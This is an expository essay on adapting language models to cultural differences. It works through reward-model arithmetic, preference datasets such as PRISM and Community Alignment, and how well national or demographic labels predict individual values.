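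Kommers and colleagues argue that language models, working with human experts, could produce and process accounts of this kind in large numbers. Their most concrete suggestion builds on qualitative coding, which social scientists already use. A researcher defines what to look for, such as how people's punctuation changes when they are enraged, and research assistants score each social media post from 0 (not present) to 3 (highly present). In their version, a language model would write a new set of definitions for each situation and apply them, and professional coders would check some of the results.

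No experiment has tested the proposal. As an early sign that it could work, Kommers and colleagues cite studies in which language models identified dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to most people but carry a hostile meaning for a chosen audience. They also warn that the method might fail and present something narrow as deep understanding, or succeed and give governments a powerful way to analyse what people write.

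If models write the descriptions themselves, the more likely problem at first seems to be that the descriptions will be poor. If the text a model learned from consists largely of what people remark on, it could write a fluent account of a family in Nanjing that is a stereotype with extra detail. Participants in the image workshops expected outsiders to mistake stereotypes for accurate portrayals, and a thick account would probably mislead outsiders more easily than a thin one. Language models look more useful for organising accounts that local people have given, because a reader can then check each interpretation against what those people said.

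### Whose account is it?

People can reasonably distrust thick accounts written by humans too. Geertz's view that the cockfight is about status is an interpretation, and another anthropologist might have given more weight to the gambling. Survey writers also interpret, as Hofstede did when he treated a wish for good ventilation as a sign of less individualism, but another team can repeat a survey with the same wording, while nobody can repeat Geertz's fieldwork. Developers could commission two independent accounts, show both to the people described and record any disagreements. This would expose one writer's preoccupations, though not assumptions that both writers share.

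Thick accounts are also hard to compare, since one about Nanjing and one about Milwaukee may cover different things. Some anthropologists defend thin description for this reason. Qadri and colleagues cite Annelise Riles, who found thick description limiting when she studied phenomena spread across many societies, and John Jackson, who regards thin description as a necessary starting point. A developer adapting an assistant to one city can manage without a comparison, but one who wants to know in which of 50 countries the assistant gives the worst advice needs the same measure in all of them.

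Even Schmer-Galunder, who argues for thick description, calls fieldwork of one to three years impractical for AI. The image workshops took far less time, at four hours for each of 37 people, or 148 participant-hours, plus preparation. But they were discussions that recorded what people said about jewellery at the Press Club, and nobody went there to look, so they share the weakness of other self-reports.

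The choice of informants is harder to defend. Local partners recruited the workshop participants by emailing institutions, past research participants and their own professional contacts. The partners looked for people from minorities, and Qadri and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply elsewhere. Still, someone without email or four free hours was unlikely to take part. Fieldwork can also miss people's views. Women could not take part in the Balinese cockfight, so an account centred on the ring would reveal little about what they thought of it. A representative survey covers a population's views more evenly, provided it reaches the people whom networks of contacts leave out.

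Schmer-Galunder adds that anthropologists developed many of their most influential concepts to serve colonial administration, by sorting people into categories they had not chosen. Many anthropologists now doubt that cultures have clear boundaries. Schmer-Galunder wants the affected communities to have authority over how others interpret them, but someone still has to speak for each community. One Pakistani participant expected officials and ambassadors to ask for flattering pictures of the country, whereas the people in the workshop wanted stray cats and electricity poles.

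Most of these problems are smaller if the survey follows thick research. A few months of interviews could reveal that the uncle matters because he lent the money. A representative sample could then show how many families borrow from relatives and whether they expect the lender to have a say.

### Does coding make a thick account thin again?

A mother in Nanjing might tell an interviewer that she borrowed from her brother to pay for her son's degree. She doesn't mind losing the money, she says, but she can't ask her brother again when her daughter needs money. A coder enters this as "family duty: 3". The number leaves out the brother and the daughter, whom an adviser would most need to know about before talking to the son.

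So coding does thin the account, whether a person or a language model does it. How much this matters depends on what the developers keep. They can store the interview beside the code, just as survey researchers can keep each respondent's answers as well as the totals. They can also train a language model on the interview itself, or give it to the model when a similar request arrives, without turning the mother's words into a number.

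Training with a reward model brings numbers back, because the model gives each reply a single score. But that score can still reflect a thick judgment if the reward model receives the details of the case. Advice to apologise to the uncle might score high for this family and low for a family that borrowed from a bank. Those details are lost if developers instead give every user in Nanjing a "family duty" setting of 3.

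Keeping the details puts the mother's privacy at risk, because her brother could probably recognise her from the interview. The code protects her better because it leaves those details out, but this also makes it less useful to her son.

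## What do annotators' preference judgments reveal about their culture?

An annotator who compares two replies to the unhappy student doesn't have to explain the choice, and may draw on knowledge they couldn't put into words. But to train an AI system, developers combine the choices of many annotators, who may come from different cultures, into a single reward model.

### From choices to a score

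Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a version of the choice formula that Tan, Carroll and colleagues discuss, with rewards in place of utilities. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of replies A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

The predicted probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. If annotators prefer A at a rate *p*, the best-fitting gap is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

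Suppose reply A tells the student to be frank with the parents, and reply B suggests speaking to an uncle first. Sixty per cent of the annotators prefer A with probability 0.9, and the other 40 per cent prefer A with probability 0.1.

1. The pooled rate for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.
2. The learned gap is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32 in favour of A.
3. A system that maximises this reward gives everyone A, which the minority would reject nine times in ten.

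The reward model would have learned a gap of about 2.2 in favour of A if trained only on the majority's judgments, and an equally large gap in favour of B if trained only on the minority's. The pooled gap of 0.32 corresponds to a mild preference for A that nobody in the example has. The model would learn the same gap if every annotator were nearly indifferent and chose A 58 per cent of the time.

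Developers usually penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour, so it may still give B occasionally. In the standard form of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*^(gap/*β*), where *β* is the weight of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and the system originally gave the two replies equally often, it would give A about 96 per cent of the time after training. The other 4 per cent of replies would be B, but they would go to users at random rather than to those who want B.

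### A vote that nobody announced

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. An annotator's culture is hidden context if developers merge the judgments without giving the model data on who made them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such merged judgments ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of replies, and a model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

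With two replies, the Borda winner is the one most annotators prefer, but adding a third reply can make the other one win. Suppose the third reply advises the student to say nothing and finish the degree. 60 per cent of annotators rank the replies frank, uncle, silent, and 40 per cent rank them uncle, silent, frank.

| Reply | Preferred to the frank reply | Preferred to the uncle reply | Preferred to the silent reply | Average |
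|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uncle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Silent | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The uncle reply gets the highest reward, although most annotators think the frank reply is best. If the developer had left out the silent reply, the frank reply would have scored highest. Which reply scores highest therefore depends partly on which other replies the developer included.

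Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also change the result by lying. If the majority claimed to prefer silence to the uncle reply, the uncle reply would fall to 40 per cent and the frank one would win with 60. A paid annotator has little reason to try this, but an organised group that wanted to influence a chatbot might.

### Who judges, and about what

Information about annotators' culture can be lost before anyone pools their judgments. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of the 115 annotators made most of the judgments in a well-known preference dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Users of the data can't tell which annotator made which judgment.

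The PRISM project (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited more widely, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI system. Most then held about six conversations each, and the dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated up to four models' replies to their opening message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. An identifier links each rating to the participant's profile.

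All the participants spoke English and worked through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. A grandmother in Nanjing who speaks only Chinese could not have taken part, though she may know more than most people about how a family there would react to the news.

PRISM let participants choose their own topics. It asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. This let people raise what was important to them, but different people hardly ever judged the same replies. If Chileans gave lower ratings than Kenyans, that might just be because the Chileans asked harder questions.

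Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, later built a larger preference dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare annotators' choices directly. But the instructions were in English, and annotators needed some English to qualify. The researchers also used a language model to write the shared prompts and told it to avoid several subjects, including emotional health and politics, which might have excluded a message from a student who hates their degree. Annotators wrote other prompts themselves, which partly makes up for this restriction.

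Most of the data that developers use after pretraining has little to do with culture. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets as cultural or not. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Use | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Training on example replies | 12% |
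| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training on reasoning | 0.8% |
| PRISM | Preference training | 50% |
| ShareLM | Record of real conversations with AI systems | 24% |

The table shows that cultural content drops sharply after pretraining, but the preference data contain more of it than the example replies, so it does not shrink at every stage as Sahu and colleagues describe. The drop is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the prompts from later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention a festival or a dish. They also sampled every language other than English equally, which gave small languages more weight than they have in the full collection. People who checked the cultural tags often disagreed with one another.

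The share of prompts with recognisable cultural content is also not much lower in UltraFeedback (18 per cent) than in real conversations (24 per cent). But these figures leave out prompts such as "I hate my degree and want to quit", which mentions no country or custom even though a good reply may depend heavily on both. A more basic problem is that an AI system supplied UltraFeedback's judgments, which limits their value as evidence of annotators' culture.

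### Four replies with the same outlook

Annotators can also reveal only what the replies they choose from allow, and Zhang and colleagues measured how narrow that choice usually is. Before collecting Community Alignment, they surveyed about 15,000 other people, 3,000 in each of the same five countries. The polling company YouGov recruited samples matching each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four short replies to each.

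Three of the four replies represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, usually one of the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The fourth was a default reply from Meta's model Llama 3.3. In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely over both axes, but replies from 21 language models to the same requests were not. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both axes.

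The evidence for the models' uniformity is stronger than the evidence for variety among people. In the main analysis, the researchers excluded every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time. About 14 of each person's 20 requests would have concerned the two axes, so a typical American's position on the map is based on five or six choices. With so few choices, people who chose at random would also have been widely scattered.

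For preference data, the models' uniformity matters most. Developers usually produce the replies for a comparison by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that four such replies included at least one expressing traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30 per cent of the time. They give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". If all four replies offer secular comfort, an annotator who wants the user's faith acknowledged can't express that preference.

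Their remedy, which they call negatively correlated sampling, is to generate a set of replies so that including one kind makes a similar one less likely. They had one model write four replies together, asking for ones "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53 per cent.

To test whether deliberately varied replies improve training, the researchers had an AI judge choose, from each set of replies to PRISM's opening prompts, the one that best expressed a given value. They trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the judge preferred the new model's replies to the original model's, with 50 per cent meaning no change. For traditional values, a smaller Llama model trained with one common method scored 49 per cent with replies sampled repeatedly from one model, 56 per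 cent with PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and 81 per cent with the deliberately varied replies. The varied replies gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons.

The experiment shows that a reward signal for traditional values is hard to learn from ordinary sets of replies. It doesn't show what people in any country prefer, because the AI judge both made the choices and scored the results. The remedy also depends on which replies a language model generates when asked for variety. For a student in Nanjing seeking advice, the model may generate one reply about freedom and another about filial duty, but none that mentions the uncle.

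The survey of 15,000 people also raises doubts about using the Inglehart–Welzel map to adapt chatbots. The map's axes separate countries well in the World Values Survey, but Zhang and colleagues found that the axes did not explain differences between the five countries they surveyed. They suggest this is because the requests were everyday and non-political. That is plausible, since people's views on God, for example, probably have little effect on which productivity tips they prefer.

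But people in all five countries chose among versions of replies that a model had written in English, so the options may not have included one that Indians would recognise as traditional. Indians also picked the excluded default reply much less often than Americans did (35 per cent of the time), which could be due to values, writing style or translation.

### Personal taste or local norm

Community Alignment instructed annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and ignore what others might value. This guards against annotators guessing what the company wants, but it also excludes what people think others in their society expect, which the earlier work on perceived norms found useful. Under these instructions, a young annotator in Delhi who prefers a frank reply should choose it, even knowing that most families would find it rude.

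For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They had native speakers rank models' answers from most to least culturally appropriate and rate them from 1 to 10. The questions covered facts, opinions, language, social norms and things that locals take for granted. To find more questions about norms and unspoken habits, native speakers studying abroad searched for posts about culture shock. This is a sensible way to notice habits, but it favours differences that surprise travellers, as Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman warned.

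The annotators agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arabic and 0.92 for Japanese. This suggests that native speakers share standards for judging replies, even if they would struggle to write them down. But the replies came from nine models of very different quality, so some of the agreement may reflect how easily annotators could spot a poor reply. They could agree that a weak model had misunderstood a proverb, for example, without sharing any view on how to treat one's parents.

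There were also very few annotators. Two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers rated the main collection, and nine more people rated samples to check agreement. High agreement among three Arabic speakers is poor evidence about a whole region from Morocco to Iraq.

Training on the judgments raised the average score of Google's Gemma2-9B from 6.49 to 6.89 out of 10 on Chinese questions and from 5.33 to 5.84 on Arabic ones. Guo and colleagues report that their data worked better than general preference data with 3 to 17 times as many examples. Mistral-7B, a weaker model, barely improved, from 3.53 to 3.61 on Chinese questions. Preference training seems to work best when the model can already produce suitable answers for annotators' choices to reinforce.

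### When annotators disagree

Agreement was much lower in a study that asked for personal ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same reply disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases.

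Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a statistical model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so average scores probably didn't differ by that much. The researchers highlight differences by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, not by country.

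People within each group also disagreed. Alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 among women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and White participants, so knowing an annotator's group would leave much of the judgment unexplained. Models trained on different groups' ratings differed in behavior by only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

The researchers' own choices had larger effects. They combined ratings of the same reply in several ways before training, then measured how much each method reduced toxicity. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, about 53 per cent more than the 0.158 achieved by using the majority's rating. Training only on replies about which everyone agreed reduced it by 0.039. In another comparison, training on ratings from a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than training on ratings from a two-point scale.

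Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, at 0.229, and an average hides disagreement. If three people rate a reply 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, but the third person raises the average to 2.3. The benefit may therefore come from counting the minority's ratings at all. The poor result for unanimous ratings could be partly due to a lack of data, since so few replies had them.

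The outcome was also a safety measure. GPT-4o-mini scored how toxic the trained models' replies were, not whether they suited the people who had supplied the ratings. Keeping every rating does not prevent pooling if all the ratings train one model, because its replies must still be a compromise between annotators who want the frank reply and those who want the uncle.

### What a comparison can't record

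Developers can fix many of these faults by collecting data differently. They can recruit people who don't speak English, ask about family quarrels as well as productivity tips, and offer replies that differ in more than wording. They can ask annotators separately what they prefer and what people nearby would expect. If they also record who made each judgment, they can tell a divided society from an indifferent one, though they still need a training method that uses this information.

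When an annotator chooses one response over another, the choice doesn't show how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a minor annoyance, but a poorer student may never learn how to afford a degree.

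Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparisons have hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit of each reply, even with unlimited data. Consistent choices can suggest strong feelings, but a careful person with a mild preference can be as consistent as a hasty person with a strong one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong feelings could let the most extreme users dominate.

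Asking people for their reasons or priorities only partly helps. In PRISM's survey, participants described the qualities they wanted in a model, but these were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing one. Kirk and colleagues note that the particular conversations, models or task design may explain this. Participants also disagreed about whether it mattered that a model fitted their values, rating its importance at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26.

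PRISM used a slider partly to try to record how strongly people felt. But Kirk and colleagues accept that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are, for much the same reasons that value surveys are hard to compare between countries.

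## How uniform are nations and demographic groups?

Developers who know who made each judgment can sort annotators by country, age, gender or religion, and use these labels to guess what other people with the same labels would want. These guesses are accurate only to the extent that people who share a label agree with each other.

### One figure, two conclusions

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that lies between groups. It equals *B* / (*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance of the group averages and *W* is the variance of people around their own group's average. It is 1 if everyone within each country gives the same answer but the countries differ, and 0 if every country has the same average.

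Suppose researchers score people on how strongly they feel bound by their parents' wishes, and the intraclass correlation across countries is 0.10. If the total variance is 1, the variance between countries (*B*) is 0.10 and the variance within countries (*W*) is 0.90.

1. **Ranking the countries.** With 1,000 respondents in each country, the reliability of a country's average is *B* / (*B* + *W*/1,000) = 0.10 / 0.1009, or about 0.99. A repeat of the survey with new respondents would put the countries in almost the same order.
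2. **Comparing two people.** Take two countries whose averages are one between-country standard deviation apart, which is √0.10, or 0.32. The difference between two people drawn at random, one from each country, has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.90), or 1.34. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both countries, the person from the higher-scoring country outscores the other about 59 per cent of the time. A coin flip would give 50.
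3. **Guessing one person's score.** Someone who doesn't know the person's country will typically be wrong by 1 standard deviation. Knowing the country reduces this to √0.90, or 0.95, an improvement of about 5 per cent.

Somebody who wants to rank countries can therefore call 0.10 ample, while somebody who wants to advise one student can call it nearly useless. Both are right. The same arithmetic gives these results for other values:

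| Intraclass correlation | Reliability of a country average (1,000 people) | Higher-country person outscores the other, countries 1 standard deviation apart | The same, 3 standard deviations apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 56% | 67% |
| 0.10 | 0.99 | 59% | 76% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 64% | 86% |
| 0.31 | 1.00 | 68% | 92% |

The reliability hardly changes from row to row, so a precise national average isn't evidence that people in the country are alike. The last column shows that nationality can still be informative when the countries are far apart and the topic is one where countries differ a lot.

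### Estimates from value surveys

Published estimates of how much cultural values vary between countries differ widely. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) report in *Does Country Equate with Culture* that Hofstede acknowledged that country accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance in answers to his questionnaire. They pooled 558 studies that used his four value dimensions or close equivalents, and found that 16 to 21 per cent of the variance lay between countries and about 80 per cent within them.

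Each data point in the analysis behind the 80 per cent figure was the average of a whole sample, and averaging cancels out most individual differences. The figure therefore does not measure how much individuals in a country differ. If 10 per cent of the variance among individuals lay between countries (an intraclass correlation of 0.10), and each study had drawn 100 people at random from its country, about 92 per cent of the variance among the sample averages would lie between countries.

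The actual figure was nearer 20 per cent, so samples from the same country must have differed for other reasons. Some studies surveyed students and others managers, in different decades and with different questionnaires. Taras and colleagues also merged some countries into regions, such as the Arab states, so differences between those countries counted as differences within a single unit. Their result is a good reason not to compare whatever samples are available, but it doesn't measure how much individual neighbours disagree.

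*Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) gives a more direct estimate, based on the World Values Survey answers of 87,882 people in 59 countries. The share of variation that lay between countries (the intraclass correlation) averaged 31 per cent for questions about sexuality and 26 per cent for religion, but 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. No question reached 50 per cent, so even where countries differed most, people differed more within countries than between them.

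The wording of a question can matter as much as its topic. Palikot and colleagues found that the importance people give to family hardly varies between countries. Yet Saucier and colleagues (2014) found some of the largest differences between countries in family roles and living arrangements, although most of their participants were students. Both can be true because people nearly everywhere may tell an interviewer that family is very important and still disagree about whether a father should choose his daughter's degree. A developer who looked only at the importance question might conclude that the unhappy student needs the same advice everywhere.

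The intraclass correlation can also be low whether people within each country mostly agree or are sharply divided. If 95 per cent of people in every country value having close friends, the countries don't differ, and a model can treat nearly everyone alike. The countries also don't differ if each is split in half over whether children should obey their parents, but then a model that treats everyone alike will be wrong about half the people.

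In *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analyzed three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Values related to autonomy, relatedness and competence were important almost everywhere. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that neither response styles nor comparison with compatriots explained these results.

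Fischer and Schwartz saw only conformity values as good candidates for measuring a culture's shared meanings. Schwartz's list of values places honouring one's parents under conformity, so nationality may be more informative than usual in the student's dilemma.

### For and against national culture

Defenders of national averages point out that much of what shapes people's values is national. Children in one country usually attend the same kind of school, and their parents live under the same laws and pension rules. Michael Minkov and Geert Hofstede, in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (2012), grouped regions by their inhabitants' average values and found that regions of the same country mostly clustered together. Akaliyski, Welzel, Bond and Minkov (2021) compared national culture to a gravitational field. They described individuals and subcultures as varying around a national centre,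 and said the nation accounts for most of the variation once researchers average people's answers by town or region.

Much of this result comes from averaging. Suppose the intraclass correlation among individuals is again 0.10, and the towns within each country don't really differ. If researchers average 25 people in each town, the variance within countries falls from 0.90 to 0.036, and the share between countries rises from 10 to 74 per cent, even though each person's answers are the same. Akaliyski and colleagues would not object, since they regard culture as collective and most individual variation as noise. Their evidence is a good reason not to assume that provincial averages must be better than national ones, but it doesn't show that either average will fit a particular student.

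Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) adapted an index from population genetics to measure how far apart countries are in their answers to the World Values Survey. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share saying yes. If 60 per cent say yes in one country and 40 per cent in another, the variance is 0.24 within each country and 0.25 in the two combined. The index is (0.25 − 0.24) / 0.25, or 0.04. If the shares were 80 and 20 per cent, it would be 0.36. Averaging the index over many questions gives an overall distance between two countries, which could help a developer decide where to retest a chatbot that worked well in the United States.

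Taras and colleagues think other categories are often better than countries for grouping people by their values. In their data, seven broad occupational categories accounted for nearly half of the variance in power distance, far more than country did. They suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have work values closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. They limit this claim to the kind of values Hofstede measured and accept that country may be the best grouping for language or customs.

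Economic freedom, corruption and long-term unemployment also did better than country in most of the tests, but they are less independent of nationality than they appear. Each is scored for a whole country in a particular period, so sorting people by these scores puts whole countries into new groups and doesn't separate a lawyer from a construction worker in the same country at the same time.

The average is open to criticism even where the country is the right unit. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke argue that it doesn't show how compatible people's values are within a culture, and propose using the distribution of values instead. A country where everyone scores 4 on obedience has the same average as one where half score 1 and half score 7, but families in the second country are likely to quarrel more about a child's degree.

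In *Writing Against Culture* (1991), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod raised the more radical objection that the concept of culture makes other people seem more alike, more fixed and more foreign than they are, and usually implies that they rank below whoever is describing them. She had lived with a Bedouin community in Egypt and recommended writing about particular people and their arguments instead of generalising about "the Bedouin".

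Better sampling would not answer her objection, because it would still produce a statement about what Pakistanis or Egyptians value. Her warning applies well to a company that writes cultural rules for a country where few of its staff have lived. It helps less with norms that people face whatever they privately think. Relatives in Nanjing may hold different views on a student's career and still expect to hear the news in a certain way, and an adviser who refuses to generalise can't warn the student about that.

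### Predicting a person from a profile

AI researchers have responded to disagreement within countries by using more detailed labels. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring disagreement in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey using entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where each *p* is the share of respondents choosing an option. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and about 1.10 when three options are equally popular. For the United States, nearly half of the questions scored above 1.0.

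Some of the disagreement that entropy measures is mild. Suppose 60 per cent of people call something very important, 25 per cent rather important, 10 per cent not very important and 5 per cent not at all important. The entropy is 1.03, although 85 per cent of respondents call it very or rather important. Entropy ignores the order of the options, and it can be higher for questions with more options.

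Zhu and colleagues then ranked personal attributes by how much they helped a statistical model predict people's answers. Religion, income or occupation was much more useful than country for predicting some values. This supports looking beyond nationality, though religion and nationality overlap. A Hindu respondent in an international survey is very likely to be Indian, so religion may predict answers partly because it indicates country.

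To find groups that agree, Zhu and colleagues combined 11 attributes, including country, age, occupation and religion, into a profile. They discarded a profile's answers to a question if people with that profile disagreed at all. But only about 32.8 per cent of the samples shared a profile with another. The rest passed automatically, because entropy, the measure of disagreement, is always 0 for a single answer. Most of the data the researchers call "high-consensus" therefore consists of answers that were never compared with anyone else's.

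Even after this filtering, the full profile left much unexplained. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained chose the respondent's exact answer 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Many of the trained model's errors were near misses, since it scored 83.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit for close answers. That may be accurate enough for estimating a population's opinion, but for one student, the difference between "agree" and "disagree" about following a parent's wishes could change the advice.

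Demographic labels have had similar trouble predicting annotators' judgments. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) found that adding information about annotators' demographic groups to a model that predicts toxicity ratings did not significantly improve its predictions. This is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that people in the same demographic group often disagreed when rating the same replies.

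In a later study, *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski and colleagues trained language models on annotators' judgments together with their demographic attributes. This time the attributes helped, but mostly because the models learned the habits of particular annotators. If only one annotator is a 58-year-old widower with a doctorate, those attributes identify him, and the model can learn that he rates everything harshly without learning anything about widowers. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by using profiles that did not appear in the training data.

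An alternative is to group people by how they judge. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) used a language model to turn a person's past judgments into a value profile, a written description of values that could have produced them. An annotator who repeatedly prefers blunt replies might get a profile that mentions honesty and impatience with ceremony. Another model then predicts the person's judgments from the profile. The profiles preserved more than 70 per cent of the useful predictive information in the original judgments.

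Sorensen also sorted people into clusters based on these profiles. The clusters predicted judgments far better than demographic groupings of the same size. We should expect some advantage, because the clusters are derived from people's judgments, unlike categories such as age and gender. The method needs a record of earlier judgments, which a new user won't have, and it could infer a value that the person would reject. But people can read their profile and correct it, which is hard to do with a prediction based on age and postcode.

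These clusters aren't cultures in the usual sense. A retired teacher in Ohio and a student in Delhi might both prefer blunt replies, but they don't share norms or pass them on to each other. A cluster may predict which reply the student would like, but not how the student's aunt would react to it.

### Models that make groups look more alike

A language model asked to answer as a member of a demographic group may understate how much the group's members differ. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities and found that the models' answers varied less than the people's. The models could also misportray a group by sounding more like outsiders imitating its members than like the members themselves.

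The way models learn makes both faults likely. Training text mixes what people write about a group with what its members write, usually without labels to tell them apart. Models are also trained to predict likely continuations, so a model asked to answer "as a Pakistani woman" may produce whatever writers most often associate with that phrase. Participants in the Pakistani image workshop complained about the same kind of stereotyping in pictures where every man had a beard.

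Asking the model to play many different people doesn't reliably fix this. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tested ten open models on two tasks that people had also done. In one, people chose which of 88 colours they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", twice for each word. If each person's two choices are close together but far from other people's, the population contains distinct ideas of the word, but if they differ as much as the choices of two different people, everyone may share one vague idea.

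None of the models matched human diversity on the colour task. Giving models different personas increased their diversity less than adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt did. Models that had been through preference training were generally less diverse than versions without it. The task was about colours rather than values such as family duty, so this is only indirect evidence about values, but it suggests that preference training, which makes models helpful, can also make the people they simulate more alike.

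Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tried to restore some variety by having a model write several perspectives for each demographic group. They measured the distance between the resulting predictions and survey answers from 131 countries, where 0 is a perfect match. For one model, Qwen3-14B, naming only the country gave a distance of 0.408. Combining the varied groups reduced it to 0.284 with groups weighted by population share, and to 0.276 with equal weights.

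The small advantage of equal weighting is odd, because weighting by population share would have given a perfect match if the model had predicted each group correctly and the shares were right. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with larger weights, which helps explain the result. The shares were also rough, because the researchers multiplied separate figures for attributes such as age and education as if these were unrelated. Better national predictions therefore don't show that the model represents the groups accurately.

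### When a group can stand in for its members

Whether to treat a group as a unit depends partly on the decision. A health service choosing one message for a whole country needs a reliable average or distribution, because the message has to appeal to a population. A chatbot answering one student has to be right about that student, and errors about other people don't cancel out an error about this one. Once the student has described their family, those details will usually be more informative than nationality.

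How reliable a group label is also depends on what it is used to predict. It is reasonable to assume that a Korean speaker expects certain honorifics towards a parent, because speakers share the language even if they disagree about politics. There is less reason to assume that the same speaker wants to obey the parent. Group labels are also safer for predicting what other people will expect than what the user wants, since everyone in a town deals with much the same neighbours.

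How much agreement is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose advice to put family first would be best for 80 of 100 students, and advice to act alone would be best for the other 20. If a mistake is equally harmful to everyone, family-first advice is the better default. But if the 20 include students with violent parents, a mistake might harm them five times as much on average. Family-first advice would then do 20 × 5 = 100 units of harm, compared with 80 × 1 = 80 for advice to act alone. A chatbot can often avoid both mistakes by asking a question first, which takes the student a few seconds.

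Developers also need to know whether the default is wrong for the same people each time. Imagine ten questions on which the default suits 80 per cent of users. If the other 20 per cent are different people for each question, everyone might get eight suitable answers and two unsuitable ones. If they are always the same people, perhaps members of a religious minority, those users get ten unsuitable answers and everyone else gets none. The default is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases, so developers can tell them apart only by counting each respondent's errors across all the questions, which requires keeping each person's answers together.

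## What do pluralistic alignment methods do with cultural differences?

A default answer that suits 80 per cent of users may fail the same minority on every question. Pluralistic alignment methods are meant to avoid this by making AI systems reflect differing values instead of one averaged set. However, "reflect" can mean several things, and a system may reflect differing values in only some of those senses.

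### Three aims for one question

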